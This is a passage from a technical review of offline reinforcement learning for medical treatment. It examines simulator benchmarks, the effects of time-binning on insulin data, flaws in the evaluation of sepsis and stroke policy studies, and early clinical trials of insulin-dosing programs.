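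For comparison, a hand-written policy simulates a clinician providing standard care. It has information about how well each treatment works on average, but not about which hidden state a patient is in. It switches treatments when one fails and avoids those that would worsen an already severe symptom. An *oracle* policy also has access to the hidden state.

| Policy | Average return | Recovered | Adverse events per 10,000 patients |
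|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 95.2 | 100% | 2 |
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | 78.0 | 95% | 20 |
| DQN | 75.2 | 94% | 25 |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | 72.5 | 91% | 22 |
| TD3+BC (Q-learning mixed with cloning) | 52.3 | 80% | 31 |
| Standard care | 39.3 | 72% | 31 |
| Behaviour cloning | 18.5 | 59% | 45 |
| AWAC (cloning weighted by estimated value) | 17.1 | 55% | 36 |
| EDAC (pessimism from many networks) | 2.4 | 47% | 46 |
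| Random treatment | −0.1 | 47% | 55 |

Cloning did badly because it copied the trial's random treatment assignments. Four of the programs beat standard care on return, and three of these also caused fewer adverse events. DQN, which uses no pessimism, did nearly as well as CQL, presumably because the trial had given every treatment to thousands of patients.

Hospital records are less varied, so a further test by Hargrave and colleagues on one of the eight illnesses is more relevant. They retrained the programs on records of the simulated clinician's own decisions. DQN's score fell from 77.0 to −59.6, far below that of random treatment. CQL fell from 79.4 to 54.3 and IQL from 76.5 to 42.6. Only CQL and TD3+BC beat the clinician's score of 47.8, TD3+BC by less than two points. Cloning improved from 24.4 to 41.5 because it now had a better policy to copy.

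The programs also needed a lot of data. With trial records, DQN was the first to overtake standard care, but it needed 2,048 patients to do so. The largest real trial of this kind had 2,876, and most have far fewer. With fewer than 256 patients, DQN did worse than random treatment. The best training length for IQL also depended on the number of records, and IQL got worse if training continued too long. The researchers could see when to stop by running the policy in the simulator, but a hospital would have to guess or rely on off-policy evaluation.

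They tested five off-policy estimators on another 131,072 simulated patients per illness. The figures below are typical errors (root-mean-square) in the estimated return.

| Estimator | Cloning | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.3 | 37.1 | 37.7 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 2.3 | 35.0 | 10.7 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 2.3 | 38.3 | 56.0 |
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 6.7 | 30.7 | 46.9 |
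| Direct prediction of the return | 12.3 | 46.9 | 106.4 |

The estimates were accurate for the cloned policy, whose choices were similar to those in the trial. For CQL, most errors were about as large as its 39-point advantage over standard care, or larger. The direct method's error exceeded the gap between random treatment and a perfect score. Weighted importance sampling was accurate enough to show that CQL was better than standard care, but its estimate for IQL was off by 35 points. Without a simulator, a hospital couldn't tell whether an estimate was as accurate as the one for CQL or as far off as the one for IQL.

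Hargrave and colleagues expect real care to be harder than EpiCare, so they regard these results as a ceiling. That seems reasonable for the estimators, because the trial's random assignment ruled out hidden confounding and no hospital has so many comparable patients. It is less clear that real care would require more data, since an illness with three treatments might need fewer records than one with sixteen. Hargrave and colleagues suggest that researchers set the number of treatments, symptoms and visits to match their own disease, to get a rough idea of how many records a method needs. They advise against treating the adjusted simulator as a model of that disease.

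EpiCare is also a weak test of long-term planning. CQL did best with a discount factor of zero, which means it maximized only the immediate reward of each treatment. This works because every hidden state has an effective treatment, so a program rarely has to accept a worse result now to get a better one later. The methods might rank differently in intensive care, where a dose can help now and harm the patient the next day.

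### What happens when researchers tidy the clock

EpiCare's patients receive treatment at regular steps, whereas real clinicians may change a dose twice in ten minutes and then leave it alone for hours. Researchers usually handle this irregular timing by *binning*, or dividing the record into equal intervals and combining the data within each one. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found that 43 of 50 healthcare studies had resampled their records to regular times. Four-hour intervals are common in sepsis research.

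They first examined how binning affects the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV who were receiving continuous insulin infusions. They looked for pairs of events in which a clinician had apparently reacted to a measurement, such as high blood glucose followed by an increase in insulin. They found 39,342 pairs of that kind, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which low glucose preceded a cut in insulin.

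Suppose a nurse measures high glucose at 14:10 and a doctor raises the insulin at 14:24. To stop later measurements from leaking into the state, careful researchers pair the dose in each interval with the average measurements from the interval before. With hourly bins, the new dose appears to respond to the glucose between 13:00 and 14:00. The high reading at 14:10 goes into the next state, where it looks like a result of the extra insulin.

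Binning reversed cause and effect in this way in over 70% of the pairs, and wider bins reversed more pairs. This is unsurprising given the short delays. If the first event is equally likely to fall at any point in a bin, a reaction 14 minutes later falls in the same one-hour bin 77% of the time and in the same four-hour bin 94% of the time. Averaging also hid dangerous episodes. For instance, readings of 3.5 and 9.5 mmol/L average to a normal 6.5, although 3.5 is low enough to need treatment.

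### A simulated trial of binning

To test whether this matters for a policy, Frost and colleagues used 30 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator, with equal numbers of adults, adolescents and children. They used 18 for training, six for validation and six for testing. The program received the patient's glucose, current infusion rate, recent carbohydrate intake and the time of day, and it chose a new infusion rate. The reward was highest when glucose stayed in a healthy range. Each run lasted 48 hours unless glucose reached an extreme, which ended the run with a large penalty.

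The researchers changed the simulator so that the time between decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours. They trained a program by trial and error in this simulator to play the part of the clinician, and stopped at 70–80% of its best performance to leave room for improvement. This stand-in clinician produced ten million ten-minute steps of data. They then prepared the data in several ways:

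- The *unprocessed* records kept the actual times of decisions.
- The *interpolated* records had a decision every ten minutes, so a dose held for an hour became six identical decisions.
- The *binned* records combined everything within two-hour or four-hour intervals.

They trained behaviour cloning, IQL and CQL on each version, with 50 training runs per combination. For the unprocessed records, IQL and CQL needed a small change to account for the varying delays. If $\Delta t$ is the number of ten-minute steps until the next decision, and $r$ is the discounted reward collected in between, the program trains $Q$ towards

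$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, V(s')$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state reached after one hour counts for 94% of its value, and a state reached after two hours counts for 89%. The ordinary formula would discount both equally.

With unprocessed records, IQL and CQL clearly outperformed the stand-in clinician. Performance fell with interpolation, fell further with two-hour bins and was worst with four-hour bins. Every program trained on four-hour bins did worse than the stand-in clinician, and up to 60% worse than the same kind of program trained on unprocessed records. Of the programs trained on altered records, only IQL with interpolation beat the clinician, and only modestly. Nearly all runs of policies cloned from binned records ended early because glucose became dangerously low or high.

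Off-policy evaluation would have hidden the failure. The researchers ran FQE on each version of the records and compared its predictions with the simulator. On unprocessed and interpolated records, it estimated the returns of IQL and CQL fairly accurately. On binned records, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. FQE was trained on the same distorted records as the policies, so its predictions contained the same errors about insulin's effects. Starting the predictions from patients outside the training group didn't reveal the problem, because the researchers had binned those patients' records too.

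FQE's accuracy on the unprocessed records may not carry over to a hospital's data. The simulated clinician varied the doses at random, the simulation produced millions of steps of data, and no hidden facts about a patient influenced the clinician's choices. A hospital can keep the original times in its records, but doing so doesn't provide these other advantages.

The size of the loss also depends partly on how the researchers ran the test. They tried each policy in a simulator with decisions every ten minutes and in one with random gaps of up to two hours, but they never tried the four-hour policies on a ward that reviews doses every four hours, where the mismatch would be smaller. The clinician's decisions came 65 minutes apart on average, so a four-hour bin combined nearly four of them. Binning might do less damage in a disease where doctors change treatment less often. Frost and colleagues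 acknowledge that their simple simulator may be unusually sensitive to the loss of information. The final test also used only six virtual patients, and the 50 training runs measure variation due to chance in training, not variation between patients.

The hospital records show that binning distorts real data, and the simulated trial shows that such distortion can ruin a policy. Nobody knows how much it has harmed published sepsis policies. Still, there is a good case for keeping the original times, because doing so requires little more than a change to the training formula.

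It does carry a risk that this simulator couldn't reveal, because the gaps between decisions were random. On a real ward, clinicians return sooner to patients who worry them, so a short gap is a sign of trouble. A program trained on the original times could learn to raise a dose because a clinician came back quickly, much as the driving network learned to brake when the dashboard light was on.

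## Retrospective studies of patient records

Much of the sepsis research in the earlier sections follows the design of *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. Their program learned from MIMIC-III how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor to give. Like the other studies in this section, theirs evaluated the learned policy using only patient records.

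### The AI Clinician

*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) describes the set-up, which later researchers have largely reused. Each patient's record runs from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, in four-hour steps, which gives at most 18 decisions. Fluid and vasopressor doses each fall into one of five ranges, which gives 25 possible actions. The original program also sorted patients into a fixed number of states, and its only reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

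Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to estimate that patients would do better under the learned policy than under the doctors' policy. With 25 possible actions at each of up to 18 steps, few patients can have received the learned policy's doses throughout, so the estimate depends on a small part of the records.

Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician in 2019. In the sepsis test described earlier, Gottesman and colleagues found that weighted estimates couldn't clearly distinguish a learned policy from random treatment or no treatment. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the five researchers behind the AI Clinician, also co-wrote Gottesman's paper.

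Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, rebuilt the dataset. They removed the fluid given in the current four hours from the state, because that is part of the action the program has to choose. If a program groups patients partly by the fluid they are about to get, each group contains few patients on other doses for comparison. Luo and colleagues also dropped patients with gaps in their records, since the original data treated the steps on either side of a gap as consecutive. And they replaced death within 90 days with death in hospital as the outcome, because three days of doses are more likely to influence it.

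### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

Doctors treat septic shock first with norepinephrine, a vasopressor, and may then add a second one, vasopressin. Nobody knows the best time to add it. In the OVISS study, published in *JAMA* as *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) reduced the timing question to one yes-or-no decision per hour, for up to 120 hours.

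The program learned from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. The researchers tested its rule on 628 other patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. At those 227 hospitals, the rule differed greatly from what doctors did.

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours from onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
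| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ-failure (SOFA) score at that point | 9 | 7 |

The rule's estimated reward under weighted importance sampling was 31 points higher than the clinicians', with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. In the 628 Californian patients alone, the interval ran from −48 to 129. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin lets doctors use less norepinephrine, so a rule that orders more vasopressin gains some reward whether or not more patients live. The rule's estimated reward was also higher than the clinicians' on the survival part alone.

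Kalimouttou and colleagues then compared hours when the doctor's treatment matched the rule's advice with hours when it did not. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital were 0.81 times as high when treatment matched the advice (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

### Why agreement with a rule isn't its effect

In the invented hospital, a rule of giving everyone the standard dose would do very well on a simple comparison of this kind, mostly because doctors gave that dose to milder cases. OVISS corrected for this distortion by adjusting for recorded severity, but it couldn't adjust for doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a dose.

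A switch to comfort care is one such reason. The rule recommends vasopressin for most patients, so a dying patient whose doctor withholds it would often count as a death after disagreement with the rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring, in which case the monitoring explains some of the drug's apparent benefit. The bias could also run in the other direction if doctors save vasopressin for patients who look sicker than their charts indicate, which would make the drug seem less useful than it is.

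The 0.81 also describes individual hours of care. If the rule says to start vasopressin at hour 4 and the doctor starts it at hour 10, the doctor agrees with the rule for three hours and then disagrees for six. A hospital that adopted the whole rule would be giving care that hardly any patients in the records received. The rule recommended vasopressin for 8,884 of the outside patients, and doctors started it in the recommended hour for only 338 of them.

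The researchers offer three defences against confounding. The first is an E-value of 1.46. A hidden factor could plausibly be that strong, because the data lacked the source of the infection and how quickly doctors brought it under control. The 1.46 can be reproduced by using the square root of the odds ratio to estimate the risk ratio, a common approximation when many patients die. The same calculation for the upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives about 1.27, so an even weaker factor could make the result compatible with no benefit.

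They also added information about the hospital and the intensive-care unit to the analysis. In the largest outside dataset, the odds ratio was then 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. The effect is in the same direction as the main result, but it could be due to chance.

Finally, they ran two falsification tests, checking for effects that shouldn't exist. They first tested whether agreement with the rule predicted death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. It didn't, but a patient's hidden frailty wouldn't predict that either, so the test could hardly have detected the confounding that matters. They then replaced the learned rule with an arbitrary one, vasopressin for everyone two hours after the onset of shock. Agreement with this rule showed no benefit (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30), which is some evidence that agreement doesn't look protective for just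 any early-treatment rule.

The result was sensitive to the study's design choices. It lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio rose to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. Longer steps record the timing of doses less precisely, so some weakening is unsurprising there. But a hospital would want a benefit that didn't depend on how researchers weighted lactate against blood pressure.

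### Emulating a trial of early vasopressin

In a *target-trial emulation*, researchers describe the trial they would like to run, including who could enter and when follow-up would begin, and then arrange existing records to resemble it. The 2026 preprint *Timing of Vasopressin Initiation and In-Hospital Mortality in Norepinephrine-Defined Shock* does this for patients who started vasopressin within 24 hours of their first norepinephrine, comparing those who started in the first six hours with those who started later.

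A patient who gets vasopressin at hour 20 must have survived for 20 hours. Counting deaths from hour zero would therefore make late treatment look better than it is, an error called *immortal time bias*. The preprint reduces this bias by starting the comparison six hours after shock begins. It found lower odds of death with early treatment in MIMIC-IV (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.61 to 0.79) and in eICU-CRD, a database of many US hospitals (0.81, interval 0.69 to 0.93).

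This comparison is simpler and clearer than agreement with a learned rule, but everyone in it received vasopressin, so it can't show whether the drug should go to 87% of patients or 31%. It also leaves out patients who improved while their doctors held off and so never got the drug. The late group therefore consists of people who got worse after a delay, which makes delay look more harmful than it may be. Some of the measurements used for adjustment may also have been taken after the early group had started the drug.

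OVISS tested its rule on the same two databases as the emulation, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker support than it seems. Their results also differ in MIMIC-IV, where the emulation found the larger benefit from early treatment but the OVISS rule started vasopressin slightly later than doctors did, at a median of five hours instead of four. Those medians cover different patients, however, because the rule would have given vasopressin to many patients whom doctors didn't treat with it. Agreement with OVISS's arbitrary two-hour rule showed no benefit, which counts somewhat against a general claim that earlier is better.

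### When the maximum dose beats the doctors

OVISS changed its result by changing its reward. Luo and colleagues tested this kind of sensitivity systematically on the rebuilt sepsis data. They compared ten policies on nine measures, in 13 groups of patients, with three rewards and five random starts, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Four of the policies came from offline or ordinary Q-learning methods, and one was trained by supervised learning to copy doctors. The other five were deliberately naive, such as giving random doses or giving everyone the maximum dose.

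The table gives some of their results for a reward based on NEWS2, a score hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse. Values closer to zero are better. The doctors' actual result was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum dose for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Supervised copy of the doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
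| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |

On the doubly robust estimate, every policy in this table scores far above the doctors, and giving everyone the maximum dose ranks second. These results are not credible. Weighted importance sampling seems more sensible, but it still ranks random doses above the doctors and two of the three learned policies. The deep Q-network ranks first on both estimates but rarely agrees with the doctors. Its F1 score for agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.06, compared with 0.33 for conservative Q-learning.

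The ranking also changed with the reward. The deep Q-network was most often the best policy under the NEWS2 reward, and conservative Q-learning was most often the best under the plain survival reward. Under a reward based on organ failure, the supervised copy was best more often than any reinforcement-learning policy.

Part of the problem comes from the model of the doctors' choices. Luo and colleagues found that the model's errors were largest for patients whose treatment it assigned a low probability, and those patients also get the largest weights. Calibrating the model's probabilities, a standard remedy, made the most extreme weights larger.

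In the same study, conservative Q-learning beat the supervised copy on nearly all measures among patients who recovered quickly but whose condition fluctuated. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning can help particular patients. However, they defined the group by how patients' risk changed over time, so a doctor couldn't identify these patients when they arrived. With 12 subgroups, three rewards and nine measures, some wins will occur by chance.

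Their main practical suggestion is to include naive policies in every evaluation. If a method estimates that always giving the maximum dose would work better than experienced doctors' decisions, researchers should also distrust its estimate for the learned policy. Passing this check doesn't show that an estimate is right. The check takes almost no extra work, but many published studies omitted it.

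### Are the weighted patients comparable?

Spear and colleagues checked for *covariate balance*, as epidemiologists routinely do. Patients on different treatments should be similar at the start of a randomised trial, but in ordinary records they usually aren't, so researchers weight each patient by one divided by the probability of receiving the treatment they got. If the probabilities are right, the weighted groups should be balanced, meaning that their recorded characteristics are similar.

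In the invented hospital, 2% of the patients on the standard dose are severe cases, compared with 80% of those on the high dose. After weighting, each of the ten severe cases on the standard dose counts as 40 patients, and severe cases make up exactly 40% of both groups.

For the sepsis data, Spear and colleagues trained a model to predict the doctors' choices among the 25 actions. They multiplied the probabilities over successive decisions and compared patients who had received different sequences of doses. By the usual threshold, the groups weren't balanced. In the test data, weighting made them more alike for only the first two steps. This rose to four steps when the researchers considered only fluids, which leaves five actions, and to five steps when they also cut the records off after five steps.

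The number of possible sequences explains much of this. Three decisions with 25 options each allow 15,625 sequences, nearly as many as there are patients in the sepsis datasets described earlier. Most sequences therefore have few patients or none, and the weights for the rest become very large.

Two common ways of controlling the weights made balance seem to improve over time when the weighting no longer had any effect. *Clipping* caps each weight at a maximum. After enough steps, every patient reaches the cap, so all weights are equal and the comparison is the same as with no weighting. The *Hájek* method divides each weight by the sum of the weights, as weighted importance sampling does. When only one patient is left with a given sequence, that patient's weight becomes 1, whatever the probability was.

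Spear and colleagues conclude that either the studies are biased, through hidden confounding or a poor model of the doctors, or the balance measures don't work over many steps. In both cases, they argue, nobody can call the existing sepsis results statistically robust. Their own model of the doctors partly supports the first possibility, since its F1 score, averaged over the actions, was only 0.48.

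A third explanation weakens their result. Their derivation assumes that correctly weighted groups will have the same average state at every step, but treatment is supposed to change the state. In the invented hospital, 60% of severe patients were stable the morning after a high dose, compared with 20% after a standard dose. Perfect weights would leave that 40-point difference in place, because the dose caused it. A working drug would therefore produce some imbalance after the first decision.

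Spear and colleagues also describe balance as a test for hidden confounding, which seems to overstate what it can detect. The invented hospital's weights would balance severity perfectly even if all ten severe patients on the standard dose were sitting up and talking. The preprint is more convincing as a warning about clipped and Hájek weights than as a measurement of bias in the sepsis studies.

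### Prognosis hidden in the reward

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* examines one apparent success that disappeared on further analysis. The preprint's only author, Kihun Rhee, works for JLK, a medical AI company in Seoul. Because the paper reports that offline reinforcement learning found almost nothing, Rhee's employment is a less obvious source of bias than it would be for a positive result.

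The study used the records of 44,894 patients admitted to 20 Korean hospitals with ischaemic stroke, in which a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain. The program chose among six combinations of drugs that prevent clots or lower cholesterol, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The reward was based mainly on the modified Rankin Scale, which measures disability three months later from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

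Rhee trained a policy with conservative Q-learning and used fitted Q-evaluation to compare its value with the doctors'. The policy appeared better by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for patients who got worse in the first three days raised the estimated gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from 743 facts known before treatment. It explained 70% of the variation, so most of the reward reflected how ill the patient had been on arrival. The new reward was the difference between predicted and actual disability:

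$$r = -\frac{\text{actual score} - \text{predicted score}}{6}$$

With this reward, the gain fell to 0.0033 (p = 0.132). When Rhee made the same correction to the penalty for early worsening, the gain was 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

In the invented hospital, the average survival rate was 89.2% for mild patients and 60.5% for severe patients. The correction subtracts these averages from the outcomes, which leaves each patient's result relative to others of the same severity. A program that ignored severity would calculate a gap of almost 25 points between the two doses with the original reward, nearly all of it due to differences in prognosis, but only 2.4 points with the corrected reward.

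But a program that used severity properly would get the same answer from both rewards, with the standard dose still looking 5 points better in mild cases and 20 points better in severe ones. In theory, subtracting something fixed before treatment changes every policy's value by the same amount, so it can't change which policy is better or by how much. The fall in Rhee's estimate therefore suggests that the program hadn't fully accounted for the available facts about the patient. This may be common when a neural network has to learn a small treatment effect alongside a large effect of severity. The correction can't remove the effect of a factor that nobody recorded.

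The corrected reward also leaves out the original's extra penalty for death and its bonus for near-complete recovery, and each reward produced its own policy. Some of the fall could come from these changes.

The estimates were also unstable. When Rhee corrected the disability score but not the penalty for early worsening, the policy looked significantly worse than the doctors, at −0.0065. The p-values come from 15 training runs on overlapping groups of the same patients, so they probably overstate the certainty. All the gains were tiny. On this scale, 0.0101 is about 6% of one point of disability, and 0.0025 is about 1.5%.

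Rhee's E-value for the 0.0101 gain was 18.37, which would normally mean that only an extremely strong hidden factor could explain the gain. But the gain shrank once the reward took better account of information already in the records. Rhee calls this *reward-embedded confounding* and argues that E-values don't test for it. Rhee's calculation is another reason for caution, because it divides the gain by its standard error, so a trivial gain gets a huge E-value if the estimate is precise enough.

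Other analyses also suggest there was little to gain. When the outcome was disability after one year, the correction reduced an apparent gain of 0.0133 in 35,744 patients to −0.0004. A direct comparison of treatments found no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes. The correction may also remove up to 27% of the real benefit, by Rhee's estimate, but allowing for that would raise a gain of 0.0033 only to 0.0045.

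The null result may not apply to other treatments. These hospitals already followed guidelines closely, and 98.3% of the recorded features didn't change between the two decisions, so there was hardly any sequence to optimise. The check is more widely useful. A researcher can train on both versions of the reward, and a large difference between the results suggests that the estimate depends on prognosis.

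### Deciding what to test on patients

Retrospective studies can rule out a policy more easily than they can show that it works. A researcher can count how many patients in a comparable condition received the proposed treatment. In the stroke registry, the first policy had an effective sample size of 94 from 44,894 patients, which was reason enough to ignore any importance-sampling estimate of its value.

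Another useful check is to estimate the value of the doctors' own policy, because the patient records already show how it performed. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, report a value of 1.94 for their learned policy and 1.84 for clinicians in MIMIC-IV. Their reward was 1 for survival and −1 for death, and 38.6% of the patients died, so the clinicians' average should be about 0.23. An alternative reward added at most 0.15 a day for up to seven days, which would raise that average to no more than about 1.28. Unless the evaluation used a different scale, its estimate for the clinicians is far too high, and the difference of 0.10 between the two policies means little.

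Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. They studied loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, in 36,570 hospital stays of patients who needed oxygen. They trained on stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested on stays from 2019. For the 2019 stays, they estimated mortality under the doctors' policy at 6.2%, the same as the actual figure.

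The program divided patients into 60 states and decided each day whether to give the drug. In 36 states, where the choice seemed to make little difference, it left the decision to the doctor. In 22, it recommended what most doctors already did. Its recommendation clearly differed from theirs in only two. Among patients who passed through those two states, estimated mortality was 2.2% under the program's policy and 3.8% under the doctors' (a difference of 1.6 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.7).

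Hidden confounding could still explain that difference, but doctors can examine two kinds of patient far more closely than they can examine a policy that changes treatment for nearly everyone. OVISS also raised the question of whether to start vasopressin at a lower dose of norepinephrine, which researchers could test in a trial. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses their rule at the bedside.

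The estimates also help in planning such a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 3.8% to 2.2%, a trial of the diuretic policy would need about 1,800 patients in each group. If the true fall is only 0.4 percentage points, the lower end of Lee and colleagues' interval, it would need about 34,000 in each group.

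## Trials with patients

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 that applied offline reinforcement learning to health care and found only three that had tested their policies on patients. Two others used simulated patients. The remaining 45, including every study of sepsis or mechanical ventilation, relied on past records alone.

The three trials dealt with insulin for type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and rehabilitation for incontinence after prostate surgery. In all three, someone can usually correct a bad recommendation before it does lasting harm, which is less often possible with a patient in septic shock.

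### Insulin doses from a learned patient model

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a program that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. The researchers developed it with the records of 12,981 patients at two hospitals in Shanghai. The program divides each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime. This binning probably does less damage than the four-hour bins in sepsis research, because the hospital in the trial measured glucose at those same seven points.

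The researchers first trained a model to predict how a patient's glucose would respond to each dose. Its average error was 2.1 mmol/L on held-out records and 2.3 mmol/L on a second test set. The target range before meals, 5.6 to 7.8 mmol/L, is 2.2 mmol/L wide, so a typical error could move a prediction from one end of the range to the other.

They then trained a policy on a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning, by minimising

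$$-\sum_t R_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\;-\;\varepsilon_1 \sum_t \hat R_t \log \pi(\hat a_t \mid s_t)\;+\;\varepsilon_2\, L_{\text{SL}}(a_t, \hat a_t)$$

In the first term, $a_t$ is the dose the doctor gave and $R_t$ is the total reward that followed. This term is the log loss of behaviour cloning, except that doses followed by good glucose readings count for more. The second term does the same for doses $\hat a_t$ that the policy tried in the patient model, using the rewards the model predicted. The third term penalises the policy for departing from the doctor's dose. The reward is highest when glucose is in a healthy range and falls to −1 when glucose drops below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L).

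Unlike MOPO, this formula does not penalise uncertain predictions, so the third term has to keep the policy near familiar doses. It seems to have done so. On held-out records, the program's doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 1.1 units of insulin. A policy this close to current practice is unlikely to transform treatment, but it is much safer to try than one that reverses most of the doctors' decisions.

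### Four steps to the bedside

Wang and colleagues tested the program in four stages:

1. Fifteen doctors and the program recommended doses for 40 past patients, and a panel of three specialists set the reference doses. The program was off by 1.18 units on average. Junior doctors were off by 1.46, those with four to seven years' experience by 1.27 and senior doctors by 0.95.
2. At a hospital whose records had played no part in training, the panel compared the program's plans with those of the treating doctors, without knowing which was which. It preferred the program's plan in 64.2% of comparisons, and in 65.8% when it repeated the review at least two weeks later.
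3. Specialists at the bedside reviewed 40 live recommendations for 20 patients and decided whether to use them.
4. The program guided the treatment of 16 patients for up to five days, and doctors could reject any dose.

The first two stages measure whether experts like the recommendations. Experts could catch a dangerous dose, but they would also mark down a dose better than their own. In the third stage, the specialists adopted 77.5% of the plans in a second review, noticeably more than in the first. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust. But people can come to trust a tool simply because they are used to it, so a higher adoption rate is weak evidence that the advice was good.

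In the fourth stage, mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24. The share of time with glucose between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below that range stayed at just over 1%. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations.

None of the 16 patients had a severe episode of low glucose, but with so few patients, the true rate could be as high as about 17%.

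The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the program. The patients were in hospital to have their poorly controlled diabetes treated. They ate standard meals, and a doctor had already chosen their initial insulin, so their glucose would probably have fallen under any competent doctor. When calculating how many patients they needed, Wang and colleagues appear to have assumed that doctors' own adjustments would lower mean glucose from 11 mmol/L by about 2.5, which is the fall they observed with the program.

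The trial was reported as patient-blinded, but its registry entry, *Insulin Titration System Based on Deep Learning*, lists it as open-label. The discrepancy matters little because all the patients received the same treatment, so there was no group assignment to hide from them. The trial is reasonable evidence that a hospital can run the program safely for a few days under specialist supervision, but it provides almost no evidence that the program doses insulin better than doctors do.

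### A randomised comparison with senior doctors

A larger trial did have a control group. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomly assigned 149 adults at three Shanghai hospitals to two groups. In one group, a program called iNCDSS recommended each day's insulin doses and doctors confirmed them on morning rounds. In the other, specialists with more than ten years' experience set the doses. Every patient wore a glucose sensor for five days, but neither the patients nor the doctors making treatment decisions used its readings.

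Glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the program and 73.6% with the senior doctors. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0.

This was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the old one. Before it began, the researchers decided to accept a loss of up to 6 points, or about 86 more minutes a day outside the target range. The lower end of the interval is a loss of 39 minutes, so the program met this criterion. The interval also includes zero, so the trial doesn't show that the program was better. If the true advantage is 2.7 points, a trial would need about 600 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

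The senior doctors in the control group did nearly as well as the program, so the program's 76.4% could suggest too large an improvement if read alone. Glucose before breakfast was lower with the program, at 7.3 mmol/L against 7.9 (p = 0.04), but this was one of more than a dozen secondary comparisons, which Ying and colleagues treat as exploratory. Neither group had a severe episode of low glucose. For the 75 patients assigned to the program, that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

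It isn't clear what kind of learning this trial tested. Ying and colleagues describe iNCDSS as a machine-learning system built from health records, but in the main text of their article they don't explain whether they trained it to copy doctors' doses or to maximise a reward. They cite a 2023 development paper for the algorithm. It isn't the RL-DITR paper, although several researchers worked on both projects. The trial isn't among the 50 studies in Frost and colleagues' review.

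If iNCDSS copies doctors, its result is about what the theory of imitation would predict. If it maximises a reward, the trial shows that such a policy can match experts, at least when specialists review its doses. Either way, the result is useful to a hospital with too few specialists, but it doesn't show whether offline reinforcement learning improves on imitation.

Other randomised trials of insulin programs don't settle this either. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) identified seven trials from 2020 to 2025, including the one by Ying and colleagues. None showed an increase in severe low glucose, but most were small and short, and the programs worked in very different ways.

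One of the seven tested a small neural network that accurately reproduces the doses of an existing automatic insulin controller. This is close to behaviour cloning with a program as the expert. Six adults used the network for a week each, and their mean glucose was 9.0 mmol/L, compared with 9.3 during a week with their usual devices. Rodrigues and colleagues note that the study was too small to show which was better. It does illustrate a modest use of imitation, which is to let a controller run on a smaller device. The network needed about 300 times less memory than the previous version.

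### Random settings within a safe range

The Parkinson's trial used records that came partly from its researchers' own experiments. *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes work with four patients who had electrodes implanted in the brain. Approved devices of this kind stimulate at a fixed strength, which drains the battery and can cause side effects such as slurred speech. The researchers wanted a policy that would adjust the strength every two seconds.

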